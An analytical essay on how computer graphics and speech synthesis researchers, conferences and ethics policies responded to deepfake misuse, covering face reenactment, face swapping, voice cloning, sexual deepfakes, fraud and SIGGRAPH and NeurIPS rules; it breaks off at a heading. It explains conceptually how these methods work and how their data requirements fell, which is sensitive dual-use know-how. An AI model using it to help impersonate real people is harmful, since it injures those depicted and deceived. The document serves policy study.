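# How computer graphics and speech synthesis researchers responded to the misuse of their work

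## How research on faces and voices became usable for abuse

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that software generates or alters, whatever the purpose. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Most of the methods behind deepfakes come from two academic fields. Computer graphics researchers wanted to dub films and animate digital actors, and speech researchers wanted computers to read text aloud in a natural voice. Since late 2017, other people have used those methods for sexual abuse, fraud and political deception. The two fields have responded with ethics sections in papers, models that laboratories announced but withheld, public contests for detection software, and consent checks in commercial services. It is harder to tell whether any of this has reduced the abuse.

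### The two communities

Computer graphics has one dominant venue, SIGGRAPH, the yearly conference of a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Papers in its journal track appear in ACM Transactions on Graphics. The field is fairly small; ACM SIGGRAPH's *SIGGRAPH 2026 Technical Papers Awards* (2026) reports a little more than 1,120 submissions that year. Much of the research on faces goes instead to computer vision conferences such as the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), which received 16,092 submissions in 2026 and accepted about a quarter of them, according to its *Technical Program* (2026). A rule that SIGGRAPH alone adopts therefore reaches only part of the relevant work, and researchers who dislike the rule can submit elsewhere.

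Speech researchers meet at Interspeech, the main conference of the International Speech Communication Association (ISCA), and at the IEEE Signal Processing Society's International Conference on Acoustics, Speech, and Signal Processing (ICASSP).

Graphics and speech research have long overlapped. In 1997, Bregler, Covell and Slaney presented a system called Video Rewrite at both SIGGRAPH and a workshop on audio-visual speech. *Video rewrite* (1997) describes how the system used existing footage of a person to make new video of her mouthing words she had never spoken. It cut the footage into short clips by speech sound, picked the clips that fitted a new soundtrack, and stitched the mouths back onto the face. Similarly, in concatenative speech synthesis, engineers cut hours of recordings into phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, and join them in a new order. The book chapter *Image-based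 facial synthesis* traces the approach from speech systems of the early 1990s to Video Rewrite.

One of the 1997 demonstrations used two minutes of film of John F. Kennedy speaking during the Cuban missile crisis to show him mouthing "I never met Forrest Gump." It would now be called a deepfake, a word that appeared twenty years later. The result was poor, and the lips fluttered, because the film contained too few of the right mouth shapes.

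### How the face methods work

Most later systems follow some version of a pipeline that Mirsky and Lee (2020) describe in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*. The software finds and crops the face in each frame, then reduces it to a simpler description, such as landmark points or a 3D model. It then generates a new face from a driving signal and blends it back into the frame.

In face reenactment, another person's expressions or speech control the face of someone in an existing video, who still looks like themselves. Face2Face, a graphics system from 2016, did this in real time on ordinary web video. It fitted a 3D model to the target's face, tracked an actor's expressions, and applied them to the model frame by frame.

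A face swap replaces one person's face with another's. The older graphics method fits a 3D template to the face in one video, renders it over the face in the other and corrects the colours, which an ordinary processor can do quickly. The method that gave deepfakes their name uses neural networks instead, as *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) explains. An encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network rebuilds an image from such a list. The software trains one encoder on pictures of both people and a separate decoder for each person. Because both faces pass through the same encoder, its numbers come to describe what the faces share, such as pose and expression, while each decoder learns one person's appearance. The software then passes a frame of person A through the encoder and person B's decoder, which produces B's face with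 A's expression.

This early version needed a new, slow round of training for every pair of people, and many pictures of both. Researchers worked to remove that requirement because, as Mirsky and Lee explain, footage of the person to be imitated is usually scarce, while footage of the person whose movements drive the fake is easy to get. They call the imitated person "the victim", though film studios face the same shortage. Their summary of published models includes a 2017 system that matched video of Barack Obama to new speech and trained on 17 hours of footage of him. A 2019 system needed between one and ten portraits of its target. Other models from those years could work with any pair of faces without training on either.

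The change widened the set of possible targets because many people have ten photographs online, while hardly anyone outside politics and entertainment has 17 hours of usable video.

### How the voice methods work

Text-to-speech went through a similar change. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) describes Tacotron 2, a system built mostly at Google that works in two steps. One network turns letters into a mel spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, on a frequency scale that follows human hearing. A second network, the vocoder, turns the chart into a sound wave. Listeners rated the result 4.53 out of 5 for quality, against 4.58 for professional recordings, though they slightly preferred the human when they heard the two side by side. The system spoke in only one voice, which it learned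 from 24.6 hours of recordings by one professional speaker.

*Deep Voice 2* (2017) showed that a single model could produce many voices while sharing most of its parameters among them, which reduced the data needed for each voice. Multi-speaker systems still usually needed tens of minutes of speech from each person.

Voice cloning, which produces speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person, became far easier once researchers separated the question of who is speaking from the question of how to speak. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, combined three networks that they trained independently:

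- A speaker encoder listens to a clip and outputs a list of numbers that characterises the voice. The team trained it on speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two clips come from the same person, with 36 million clips from 18,000 people.
- A synthesiser based on Tacotron 2 takes text together with those numbers and produces a spectrogram.
- A vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound.

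A 2018 system could copy a new voice from about five seconds of speech, without a transcript or further training. The copies were recognisable but imperfect. In one set of tests, listeners rated how closely they matched speakers the system had never heard in training, giving an average of 3.28 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for two real clips of the same person and 2.25 for clips of two different people of the same sex.

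Jia and colleagues recognized that their system might restore a voice to people who have lost their own, but might also let someone impersonate a speaker without consent. Writers on research ethics call this dual use. Jia and colleagues reported that generated voices were easy to tell from real ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but telling them apart is harder for a parent on a bad phone line than for a researcher running a test.

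### The Reddit account

For two decades the misuse of this research was mostly hypothetical. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) dates the word "deepfake" to November 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" published fabricated intimate videos that he had made by swapping in celebrities' faces. By mid-January 2018, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*, members of related forums had built FakeApp, a program that let people who could not code use the method. Reddit banned the main forum in February.

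FakeApp, a tool that anyone could use, appeared about two months after one hobbyist's videos. People immediately found other uses for it. In 2018, BuzzFeed used it to make a video of Obama giving a talk, which drew attention to political impersonation.

### Who the harm falls on

The same program can produce political fakes and sexual ones, which can harm different people. *Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) separates harm to the viewer from harm to the subject. Viewers are harmed when they believe something false, as when a scammer uses a friend's likeness to ask for money or a fake President Biden tells voters to stay away from the 2024 New Hampshire primary. The person depicted is harmed when someone uses their likeness in a way they never agreed to, even if no viewer is fooled. The main case is sexual deepfakes, meaning sexual synthetic media of a real person made without consent.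 Many fakes cause both kinds of harm.

A voter who reads an "AI-generated" label on the Biden fake knows the message is fake and can ignore it. Labelling a sexual deepfake does less good, because the picture stays online and the woman in it is still recognisable. Forums that trade in such material already mark it as fake, and people still use them. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, concluded in a 2024 case that "labeling manipulated content is not appropriate in this instance", since the injury came from people sharing and viewing the images. Qiwei and colleagues also worry that where a platform's rules reward disclosure, an honest label may protect the uploader from removal.

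They also argue that technical research has concentrated on protecting viewers from deception. Of 39 highly cited papers from 2020 to 2025 on detecting or marking synthetic media, 34 did not mention sexual deepfakes, five mentioned them in passing, and none designed a defence around them. The search terms bias this result somewhat, because "detection", "forensics" and "watermark" mostly find tools for telling real from fake and tend to miss other work, such as altering photographs so that a model cannot learn the face. But those are the tools the field has cited most, and the gap is too wide for the search terms alone to explain.

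Definitions of deepfakes show the same emphasis. Liu and colleagues used a language model to classify the definitions in 659 papers and found that 94.7 percent treated deepfakes as deceptive. Their scheme also classifies intimate imagery made without consent as "deceptive" because it has no other category for it.

### From a paper to routine misuse

A published method does not harm anyone by itself, and plenty of alarming demonstrations lead nowhere. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, tried to say what happens in between. They start with three ways in which research can be hazardous:

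- **Product hazard**: the research yields software that people can use directly for harm, with little skill. FakeApp fits this description.
- **Data hazard**: the research yields code, trained models, training data or detailed instructions. These help people who have some technical ability and no research team.
- **Attention hazard**: the research, or the publicity around it, points people towards a harmful use that had not occurred to them.

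The remedies can conflict. A researcher worried about attention hazard will avoid telling journalists that voice cloning could help fraudsters, but telephone companies may do nothing about faked caller numbers until the public is worried.

Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a path from awareness to deployment to sustained use, with voice cloning as their running example. Groups that already do something similar easily become aware of a new method. People who edit voice clips for political ends will notice a demonstration of cloning, and so might a phone scammer, though the scammer may still have to persuade a boss that it is worth paying for.

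Deployment depends on how much skill and material a method requires. The 2018 paper by Jia and colleagues describes its design in detail, and the synthesiser and vocoder were trained on public datasets, but the speaker encoder was trained on a private collection of Google voice searches. A capable engineer who read the paper would have known how to build the system but lacked that collection. Free software that included a trained model would have let a scammer clone voices without the engineer or the private data. A commercial service that requires consent makes misuse harder again, by an amount that depends on how difficult the requirement is to evade. Surrounding conditions also matter. Phone scams are an established trade with scripts that can accommodate a cloned voice, and in the United States in 2019 it was easy to make a call appear to come from a relative's number.

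Sustained use requires that the method be worthwhile for the criminal. A scammer who finds that calls with cloned voices earn no more than ordinary ones, or bring the police sooner, has reason to stop making them. He may also overestimate or underestimate the returns. Ovadya and Whittlestone cited a BBC report from July 2019 of criminals using fake voices to steal money, so voice cloning was well into deployment by then, though such a report cannot show that the practice had become routine.

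They call the overall movement the access ratchet, because each step makes a capability easier to obtain and steps back are rare. They therefore reject the argument that a method must be safe because nobody has misused it yet, since it might be years or only a weekend's work away from a usable product. Face2Face is their example of a method that was slow to become one. Three years after its publication, nobody had built an easy-to-use product on it, and they thought this made harmful use "vastly less likely".

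Comparing that with the two months from the Reddit videos to FakeApp doesn't establish that keeping code private works, because demand for an easy tool may have been greater for face swaps than for reenactment. A face swap puts a chosen person into existing pornography, while reenactment changes the expression of someone already in the video.

Ovadya and Whittlestone acknowledge several obstacles to holding research back. Two pieces of work that look harmless can be combined into something harmful. Speaker verification, for example, can check that people are who they claim to be, but Jia and colleagues used it in voice cloning to capture a person's voice. Progress also comes in small steps, so it is hard to say which paper should have been stopped as the material required fell from 17 hours of video to ten portraits. And if one researcher abstains, a rival may produce the result instead.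 Ovadya and Whittlestone still see a point in restraint because slowing progress can leave time to build defences, though this claim needs to be checked against evidence.

### What would count as slowing abuse

Showing that a response slowed abuse requires a measured outcome and an estimate of what would have happened without the response. The outcome has to be abuse itself or something close to it, such as the number of victims, the number of new images in circulation, the money lost or the price of a commissioned fake. Detector accuracy and the number of papers with an ethics section measure effort instead. Qiwei and colleagues likewise say that defensive researchers should show that their systems reduce the prevalence of abuse.

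Estimating what would have happened without the response is the harder part. A before-and-after comparison is reliable only if nothing else changed, which is rare for a technology that improves every few months. It is better to compare the affected site or tool with similar ones that the response didn't affect, or with a weighted average of them, which statisticians call a synthetic control.

A response can end in several ways, and each calls for different evidence.

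| Outcome | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Total abuse falls below the level it would have reached | A fall that remains after counting the places abuse could move to |
| Higher cost | Abuse takes more money, time or skill | Prices, failed attempts, people who give up |
| Delay | Abuse reaches the same level, but later | The time until a free system of similar ability appears, and evidence that abuse waited for it |
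| Displacement | Abuse moves to another tool or site and the total does not fall | Matching growth elsewhere |
| No visible effect | Nobody can detect a change | A measurement sensitive enough to have caught one |

Many technical defences are meant only to make misuse harder. Qiwei and colleagues concede that no protection for photographs will stop a determined expert, but argue that the added difficulty may still deter teenagers and former partners, who they believe account for much of the harassment. This is plausible, but it remains a prediction until someone counts the people who gave up.

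Claims that a ban merely moves misuse elsewhere are hard to prove. When CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people, the models turned up on Hugging Face, a larger host. But the total may still have fallen, because some of CivitAI's users may never have followed.

Counts of known deepfakes are weak evidence of how much abuse occurs. They include only what somebody has found, so they rise when more people search and fall when the material moves into encrypted chats. Often the victim has to do the searching. Definitions also differ, so a count of face-swapped videos will miss images made with software that undresses people in photographs. Even careful writers draw too much from such figures. Qiwei and colleagues write that sexual deepfakes probably make up more than half of all use of generative AI, but two of the three reports they cite concern one chatbot, Grok,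 and the third estimates the pornographic share of deepfake videos.

Comparing the number of image requests before and after a safeguard is introduced can be badly misleading, because demand can change sharply for other reasons. In late December 2025 Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, shared an image it had produced of an undressed woman. Users asked Grok for roughly 311,000 images in the week before his post and 4.4 million in the week after. The same safeguard would have seemed to fail badly if introduced just before the post, and to succeed if introduced at the peak, once users lost interest.

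## What SIGGRAPH and the speech conferences asked of authors

While face and voice synthesis was becoming usable for abuse, the conferences that published the research asked authors almost nothing about misuse. Some authors raised the subject anyway, often under the heading "Ethical Considerations", and a few organisers held workshops. SIGGRAPH's submission policy still had no ethics clause in 2022. In 2020, NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that also publishes voice cloning research, required every author to discuss the social consequences of their work, but it replaced the requirement with a checklist a year later.

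### The reenactment papers

Neither SIGGRAPH nor CVPR required authors to discuss misuse between 2016 and 2018, when both published research on manipulating video of people's faces. Face2Face, at CVPR 2016, proposed its method for dubbing films and for video calls between people who speak different languages. Synthesizing Obama, at SIGGRAPH 2017, matched video of Barack Obama to recordings of his voice. It suggested that the system could save bandwidth in video calls and help people with hearing loss to lip-read telephone conversations. Deep Video Portraits, at SIGGRAPH 2018, let users control a filmed person's head and eyes as well as their expression, and again gave dubbing as a main purpose.

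*Synthesizing Obama* contained something close to a safeguard. Its method worked only with audio in the voice it had learned. As Fried, Tewari and colleagues pointed out in *Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video* (2019), the words therefore had to come from Obama or a good impersonator. Seitz told his university's news service in 2017 that the team had deliberately avoided putting other people's words into someone's mouth.

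Later researchers treated that limit as a shortcoming. In *Everybody's Talkin'* (2020), Song, Wu and colleagues listed it among the weaknesses of earlier work and designed a network to remove it. The network strips the audio of whatever identifies the speaker and keeps what determines the movement of the mouth, so anyone's speech can drive anyone's face. The system needed at most 15 minutes of video of the target. A technical limit works as a safeguard only until somebody removes it, and academic researchers have a reason to do so because they can publish the result.

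### Workshops, and an attempt at a code

SIGGRAPH took up the subject in August 2018, half a year after Reddit banned the main forum for face-swapped pornography. The organisers listed in ACM SIGGRAPH's announcement, *Truth in Images, Videos, and Graphics*, were Irfan Essa of Georgia Tech; Hany Farid, who studies the detection of manipulated images; and Chris Bregler, who had built Video Rewrite in the 1990s and by then worked at Google. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and Hao Li, a graphics researcher who specialised in digitising human faces and bodies, were among the speakers. The topics included Synthesizing Obama, research on detecting manipulation, and a Victorian war photograph that the photographer had probably staged.

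The organisers wanted participants to think about the responsibilities of both the builders and the users of such tools. They said the harm was to truth, because altered images made journalism harder and changed what people believed. They did not mention sexual deepfakes, which had made the technology notorious that winter, and all six listed speakers were computer scientists.

A second workshop followed at SIGGRAPH Asia in 2019. In *Frontiers Workshop on Truth in Graphics and Future of AI-Generated Content*, Li, Martin and colleagues (2019) observed that anyone could now produce effects that had once required a studio, and proposed to discuss how researchers could "ensure that our techniques are not misused". They put algorithmic bias on the same agenda, with examples such as a computer-judged beauty contest that marked down dark skin. Bias is a serious problem but differs from misuse, because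 researchers can try to repair a biased system, whereas a face-swapping tool is working properly even when someone uses it for abuse.

The clearest account of what came of the workshops is an essay by Adam Bargteil, then chair of ACM SIGGRAPH, the society behind the conference. It appeared in the society's *Chair's Corner* shortly before the 2021 conference. Bargteil wrote that members had tried to codify acceptable uses of their image and video manipulation technology, but this "proved too difficult a task". Others had suggested an ethics section in papers or on review forms, but this had "not yet gained traction". He thought the community had left discussion of harmful effects largely to the press, which was "probably a mistake".

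Bargteil did not explain why the code failed, but the difficulty is easy to see. Changing what a filmed person appears to say is ordinary dubbing if she has agreed and the audience knows, but it may be defamation if she has not agreed, even though the two edits can be technically identical. A code of acceptable uses would therefore have to regulate the people who use the software, most of whom have never heard of ACM SIGGRAPH and are not members it could expel. The society could instead have regulated what its own authors release, but that would have been a different kind of code and would probably have been less popular.

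The ACM's own Future of Computing Academy, a group of early-career researchers, had also already proposed, in March 2018, that peer reviewers expect every computing paper to discuss its likely negative effects. But ACM SIGGRAPH had a reason to be wary of asking more of authors. In a later essay, Bargteil complained that graphics researchers were leaving for neighbouring conferences that carried as much credit and required less work, and that submissions to SIGGRAPH were flat while those to CVPR and NeurIPS were rising sharply. He did not connect this to ethics, but anything that lengthened a SIGGRAPH paper would have added to the problem.

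In his talk *Creating, Weaponizing, and Detecting Deepfakes*, Farid gave SIGGRAPH attendees an overview of how people make deepfakes and how to recognise them. The ACM SIGGRAPH History Archives list a 2023 workshop on whether technology, art or policy should build trust in computer graphics and AI. In the 2020 podcast, the chair of the 2021 papers programme discussed deepfakes with Bregler, Nießner and Eakta Jain, who studies privacy, and then with an artist who makes face-swap videos for entertainment. SIGGRAPH ended its notes to the episode with an invitation: "Submit your deepfakes or related research today!" The wording was presumably a little joking, but the conference did want more of this work.

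### What Fried and colleagues undertook to do

Fried and colleagues wrote the most careful early ethics section in this line of research, in the introduction to their 2019 paper. Their tool let an editor change what a person says on video by typing into the transcript. The software searched existing footage of that person for mouth movements that matched the new words, joined them on a 3D model of the face, and used a neural network to turn the result into realistic video. In a user study, people judged the edited clips real 59.6 percent of the time.

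The section opens with the benefits to film editors, who could accommodate small script changes without a reshoot, and to teachers, who could adapt an instruction video to different audiences. The authors then acknowledge that "bad actors" might use such technology to falsify statements and slander prominent people, and propose four kinds of remedy.

**Disclosure.** Viewers should know that a video is synthetic. They might know from a statement in the video, from a watermark (a signal that identifies the source of generated media), or from context, as when they know a film is fiction. Whoever makes the video chooses whether to tell them, and unlike a film studio, a person who wants to deceive viewers has a reason to hide it.

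Editors should get the performers' permission for any alteration before they share the video "with a broad audience". This qualification sensibly lets a film crew try several versions of a line before asking the actor, but it also excludes much abuse, which has a small audience. A fraudster may need to convince only one employee, and someone who harasses a former partner may send a fake only to her family.

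Researchers should keep developing ways to identify manipulated video. Fried and colleagues argued that publishing the technical details would help, because people who build detectors need to know how the fakes work. This is a real benefit, and some of the researchers behind Face2Face helped build FaceForensics, a collection of manipulated videos for training detectors. But the same details also help anyone who wants to rebuild the tool, and the section includes no estimate of which group gains more.

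**Law.** A public debate should lead to regulation that balances the risk of misuse against creative work to which everyone has agreed.

All four are reasonable, and few papers in 2019 offered as much. But the authors described what they believed was critical or essential and left almost all of it to users, other researchers and legislators. They did not say that their software would add a watermark or block use without a performer's permission.

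### The papers that followed

The main protection for ordinary people in 2019 was that the tool needed more than an hour of video of its target and took hours to produce a few seconds of output. The ethics section did not list these limits as a protection. They were consistent with the paper's description of the victims as "prominent individuals".

Two of the same researchers, Ohad Fried and Maneesh Agrawala, helped to remove both limits within about a year. *Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting* (Yao, Fried and colleagues, 2020) named slow processing and the need for hours of footage as two of four reasons why existing tools were impractical. Its method needed two to three minutes of footage of the target speaker and took about 40 seconds to make a six-word edit.

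They did this by shifting the recording work to an actor, who spent an hour reading aloud a standard set of sentences that covers the common combinations of sounds in English. The team analysed that video once and supplied it with the system. When a user types new words, the software searches the actor's footage for matching sequences of sounds and takes the corresponding mouth movements. One neural network adapts those movements to the target's mouth, and a second renders the picture. Viewers judged 56.2 percent of sentence-length edits and 64.9 percent of phrase-length edits to be real, slightly higher rates than for the slower method.

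Yao and colleagues mention in passing that some earlier tools required the target to read such a set of phrases aloud. That requirement worked as a consent check, because a person who has to read sentences to a camera knows that someone is making a model of her, even if she has not agreed to everything that may follow. Nobody had designed it as a safeguard, so nobody had to justify removing it. An ethics section would be a good place to examine changes like this one, where a paper removes an inconvenience that also protected people.

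The system produced video without sound. For the sound, Yao and colleagues suggested recording the actor, using ordinary text-to-speech, or cloning the voice, for which they cited Jia and colleagues (2018). Misuse is harder for authors to assess when picture and sound are produced separately. Face and speech researchers can each point out that their own method does not produce a complete video with speech, although a user can combine the two in an afternoon.

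*Everybody's Talkin'*, by Song and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, also includes a paragraph on ethics. It names slander, media manipulation and propaganda as possible misuses. The remedies it proposes resemble those of 2019 but leave even more of the work to other people.

| Measure | Fried and colleagues, 2019 | Song and colleagues, 2020 | Who would have to act |
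|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Viewers can tell from context, a statement or a watermark | A legal duty to label edited video | Users, lawmakers |
| Consent | Performers give permission before wide sharing | A legal duty to obtain informed consent from everyone shown | Users, lawmakers |
| Detection | Researchers keep developing forensic tools | The authors "strive" to develop detection methods | Researchers |
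| Enforcement | Public debate leads to suitable laws | Heavy fines for offenders | Lawmakers |
| Vigilance | Not mentioned | The public reports suspicious videos to the authorities | Viewers |

Song and colleagues assigned only the detection effort to themselves, and they set no date, named no product and promised no data. China did adopt rules in 2022 that require labels on synthetic media and the consent of people whose faces or voices a service edits, though the paragraph in their computer vision paper is unlikely to have been the reason.

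MakeItTalk, a 2020 system that animates a single portrait to match a recording, is the exception. The paper says that its published code adds a watermark to the videos it generates, to make clear that they are synthetic. Anyone can check this by running the code. The protection is modest because people who can edit the code can remove the watermark, but it will stay by default on videos made by users who never think about it. Like any label, it protects viewers more than the person shown. One of the authors, Eli Shechtman of Adobe, had also worked on the 2019 paper, so the habit of writing about ethics may have spread partly through people who moved between projects.

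By January 2026 the task that Fried and colleagues had described was close to a commercial product. *EditYourself* (Flynn, Paier and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the company Pipio AI, presented a system that adds, removes and retimes speech in existing video to match an edited transcript. The system can also start from a single frame. The team took a general-purpose video model, which generates video of any subject from text or images, and trained it further to edit speech. This weakens any rule that applies only to research on faces, because much of the ability now comes from a model that someone else trained for other purposes.

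### SIGGRAPH's rule

SIGGRAPH eventually added a paragraph on ethics to its submission policy for 2023, in *Research Excellence*. The policy for 2022, in *Groundbreaking Research*, had covered double submission, plagiarism, anonymity and attempts to lobby reviewers, but not ethics. The organisers repeated the new paragraph almost word for word in the calls for 2025, *The Apex of Innovation*, and 2026, *Accelerate Progress*.

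SIGGRAPH notes that computer graphics has "an increasing societal impact" and asks authors to know and follow the ACM's code of ethics, under which computing professionals should avoid harm and analyse the possible risks of their systems. Authors who experiment on people should also follow the ACM's policy on human participants. The committee judges each paper "solely based on its technical merits and novelty". If it recommends acceptance and the paper "raises an ethical issue", an ACM body evaluates the paper and can recommend changes or, in extreme cases, rejection. The chair of the papers programme makes the final decision.

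Authors do not have to write anything about misuse, whether by naming a possible victim, describing a safeguard or explaining a decision to release code. But the conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds, which is a stronger sanction than any that authors face over a voluntary ethics section.

There are good reasons to judge a paper's ethics separately from its technical merit. Reviewers know about geometry and rendering, but most have no training in assessing social harm, and a specialised body may treat similar papers more consistently. However, the arrangement depends on someone noticing a problem, and the policy does not define an ethical issue or assign anyone to look for one. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which belongs to the same association, gives its reviewers a larger role. If they or the chairs have concerns, the programme chairs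 consider whether the work is ethically sound. FAccT also warns authors that approval from a university ethics board may not be enough.

The timing also limits what SIGGRAPH's review can prevent. For the 2026 conference, authors submitted papers by 22 January and could respond to reviews until 12 March, and the committee met after that. The ethics evaluation comes later still, because it covers only papers that the committee wants to accept. In the meantime, authors may post their papers on a public preprint server if they do not publicise them, according to SIGGRAPH's *Technical Papers Frequently Asked Questions*. A method may therefore have been public for two months before an ACM body considers whether it is too dangerous. Rejection would then deny the authors a prestigious publication but leave the method public, though it could still discourage other groups from starting similar work.

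SIGGRAPH releases no information about rejected submissions, so outsiders cannot easily learn whether the ACM has ever used this power against a synthesis paper. This confidentiality protects authors from embarrassment, but also means that a rejection on ethical grounds would set no public precedent.

SIGGRAPH's other rules are far more specific. The organisers list nine grounds for rejecting a paper without review, including plagiarism, advertising and files that secretly contact the author, but misuse is not among them. In one of their examples, an author who discovers after acceptance that he had no right to use a picture of Bart Simpson must offer a similar replacement or lose his place. Authors need permission from whoever owns their footage, or a rationale for doing without it, but the copyright rules do not cover the people who appear in it. A separate page for reviewers, SIGGRAPH's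 *Ethics of the Review Process*, is about confidentiality, conflicts of interest and politeness. Bargteil had complained in his essay that the word "ethics" covers too many things, and on this page it means how researchers should treat one another.

SIGGRAPH does not require code, and it tells reviewers not to penalise papers that come without it. But authors who promise code during review must publish a working link by the publication date, which is 3 July in 2026. The organisers could apply the same rule to safeguards. Authors who said that their released software would carry a watermark or check for consent would then have to show that it did. This would take little extra work, though some authors might respond by promising less.

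Another provision mildly discourages restraint. The SIGGRAPH policy for 2026 does not require authors to compare their results with methods whose code or data is unpublished. This is fair to researchers who would otherwise have to rebuild a rival's system from a description, but a team that withholds code for safety reasons can expect fewer comparisons and probably fewer citations.

### The speech conferences and Barnett's count

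The organizations that run the speech conferences also have ethics rules, but these mostly concern the conduct of research. The IEEE, which runs ICASSP, requires authors who experiment on people to state whether an ethics board approved the work. That protects volunteers who record sentences or rate audio clips, but not a stranger whose voice somebody later copies with the finished system. ISCA's code for Interspeech authors covers matters such as plagiarism and who qualifies as an author.

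Speech researchers were largely left to decide for themselves what to discuss, and they wrote much more about benefits than about harms. Julia Barnett measured the difference in *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (2023), a systematic review of research on software that generates speech or music. Her search found 884 papers, of which she analysed 171. About 65 percent of those named a possible benefit of the work, but only 16 papers, or just over 9 percent, discussed any possible harm. Those 16 raised serious harms, including fraud, deepfakes and copyright infringement.

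The count has limits as evidence about voice cloning. It includes papers on music, where the worries are different and impersonation may not arise. Authors may also have considered harms without mentioning them, and papers at Interspeech and ICASSP are short, traditionally around four pages of text. But lack of space cannot fully explain the omissions, since roughly seven times as many papers mentioned a benefit as a harm, and a benefit takes about as much space to mention.

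Barnett's review also predates much of the recent growth in commercial voice cloning, and practice may have improved since. Some authors discussed misuse without being required to, including Jia and colleagues in 2018 and Microsoft's researchers in 2023, when they presented their voice cloning model VALL-E. Her figures are most useful as a measure of what researchers do when nobody asks them to discuss misuse.

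### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2020 the NeurIPS organisers did require every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and its future consequences for society, both positive and negative. Authors whose work was theoretical could write that such a discussion did not apply. Reviewers could flag papers that raised ethical concerns, and specialists then looked at some of the flagged papers.

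The organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, with questions including whether the authors had discussed possible negative effects. Answering no was not in itself a reason to reject a paper. Later versions are more demanding in form. Authors must include the checklist, and one question is about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse, such as image generators.

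The guidance that accompanies the checklist uses deepfakes to show where responsibility begins. Researchers who improve the quality of generative models may reasonably point out that people could use their work to make deepfakes for disinformation. Those who develop a general method for training neural networks need not mention that it would also let people train deepfake models faster. This distinction is workable, and it gives authors some protection against having to imagine every use of a piece of mathematics. Under it, the reenactment and voice cloning papers are clearly among those that should discuss misuse. The example is again about deception, though, so an author could follow it closely and write a complete answer without thinking of sexual deepfakes.

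Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected and studied the 2020 statements in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022). They concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clear guidance on what authors should write, and open discussion of the results. The 2020 rule provided weak incentives and guidance. It was introduced a few months before the deadline, when researchers had mostly finished their projects. They had little experience of writing about society, and a thoughtful statement benefited them no more than a vague one. In a 2021 study of a sample of the statements, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos found that they varied in how specifically and how confidently they described consequences.

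A checklist takes less work and makes answers easier to compare, but it also makes it easier to answer without thinking. Neither format commits authors to anything after publication.

### Whether ethics sections change behaviour

The objection that ethics sections bind nobody is correct, though limited. Someone who downloads a face-swapping program has probably not read the paper behind it, and would break no agreement by ignoring its authors' wishes. No conference checks a year later whether authors built the detector they hoped for. An ethics section can also accompany any decision about releasing software. The paper on DeepFaceLab, a widely used face-swapping program, defended its developers' decision to make it freely available.

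Defenders of the ethics sections can answer that they are meant for other researchers. A student who has read ten papers with a section on consent may be more likely to build a consent check into their own system, or to ask a supervisor whether the trained model needs to go online. The 2019 paper made a general appeal for watermarks and MakeItTalk's program later added one, which is consistent with this argument. But this is a single case, the two papers had an author in common, and the programmers might have added the mark anyway. Over the same period, the amount of footage these systems needed continued to fall, with no visible sign that the ethics sections slowed the decline.

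A trial at Stanford University offers better evidence that written reflection can alter research. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes how applicants for AI research grants had to write down their project's risks to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from several disciplines discussed the plans with the applicants, who received no funds until the process was complete. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58 percent felt that the process had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 37 to 77 percent, and researchers who felt influenced did not necessarily build something safer.

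The Stanford applicants, however, wrote before they had built anything, when the design was still easy to change. They had to answer a panel that could ask further questions and delay something they wanted. Researchers usually write a conference paper's ethics section in the last week before a deadline, about a finished system, for reviewers who may have been told to judge only the technical work.

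Ethics sections could do some harm. Reviewers and journalists may read a paragraph of concern and wrongly assume that somebody has dealt with the problem. A list of possible crimes might also give readers ideas, although by 2019 newspapers were describing such crimes to a much larger audience. Both effects are probably small, and neither is a good reason to go back to publishing papers that don't discuss misuse.

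No published study appears to link ethics sections, or any conference rule on misuse, to a fall in abuse. Researchers have so far counted statements, classified their contents or asked other researchers how they felt. A researcher could test the effect of the 2020 requirement, because NeurIPS imposed it in a single year and the main graphics and speech conferences did not. The test would take papers on generating faces and voices from all of these conferences, before and after the change, and compare how many came with public trained models and how many of those models had a working safeguard. That would measure the effect on what authors release. Measuring the effect on abuse would also require finding out which of the released models ended up in the tools abusers use.

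## Open-source face-swap tools and the research code behind them

Researchers know something about which code abusers use, because makers of sexual deepfakes used to discuss their software in public. They did so mainly on MrDeepFakes, a website with a video library and a forum for technical help and paid commissions. It opened in 2018, after Reddit banned the original forum, and closed in May 2025 (NHPR, *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025). In October and November 2023, Han, Li and colleagues collected the site's public posts and the descriptions of its 42,986 videos, which had drawn more than 1.5 billion views (*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, 2025). They did not download the videos or contact the members.

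### DeepFaceLab, FaceSwap and Roop

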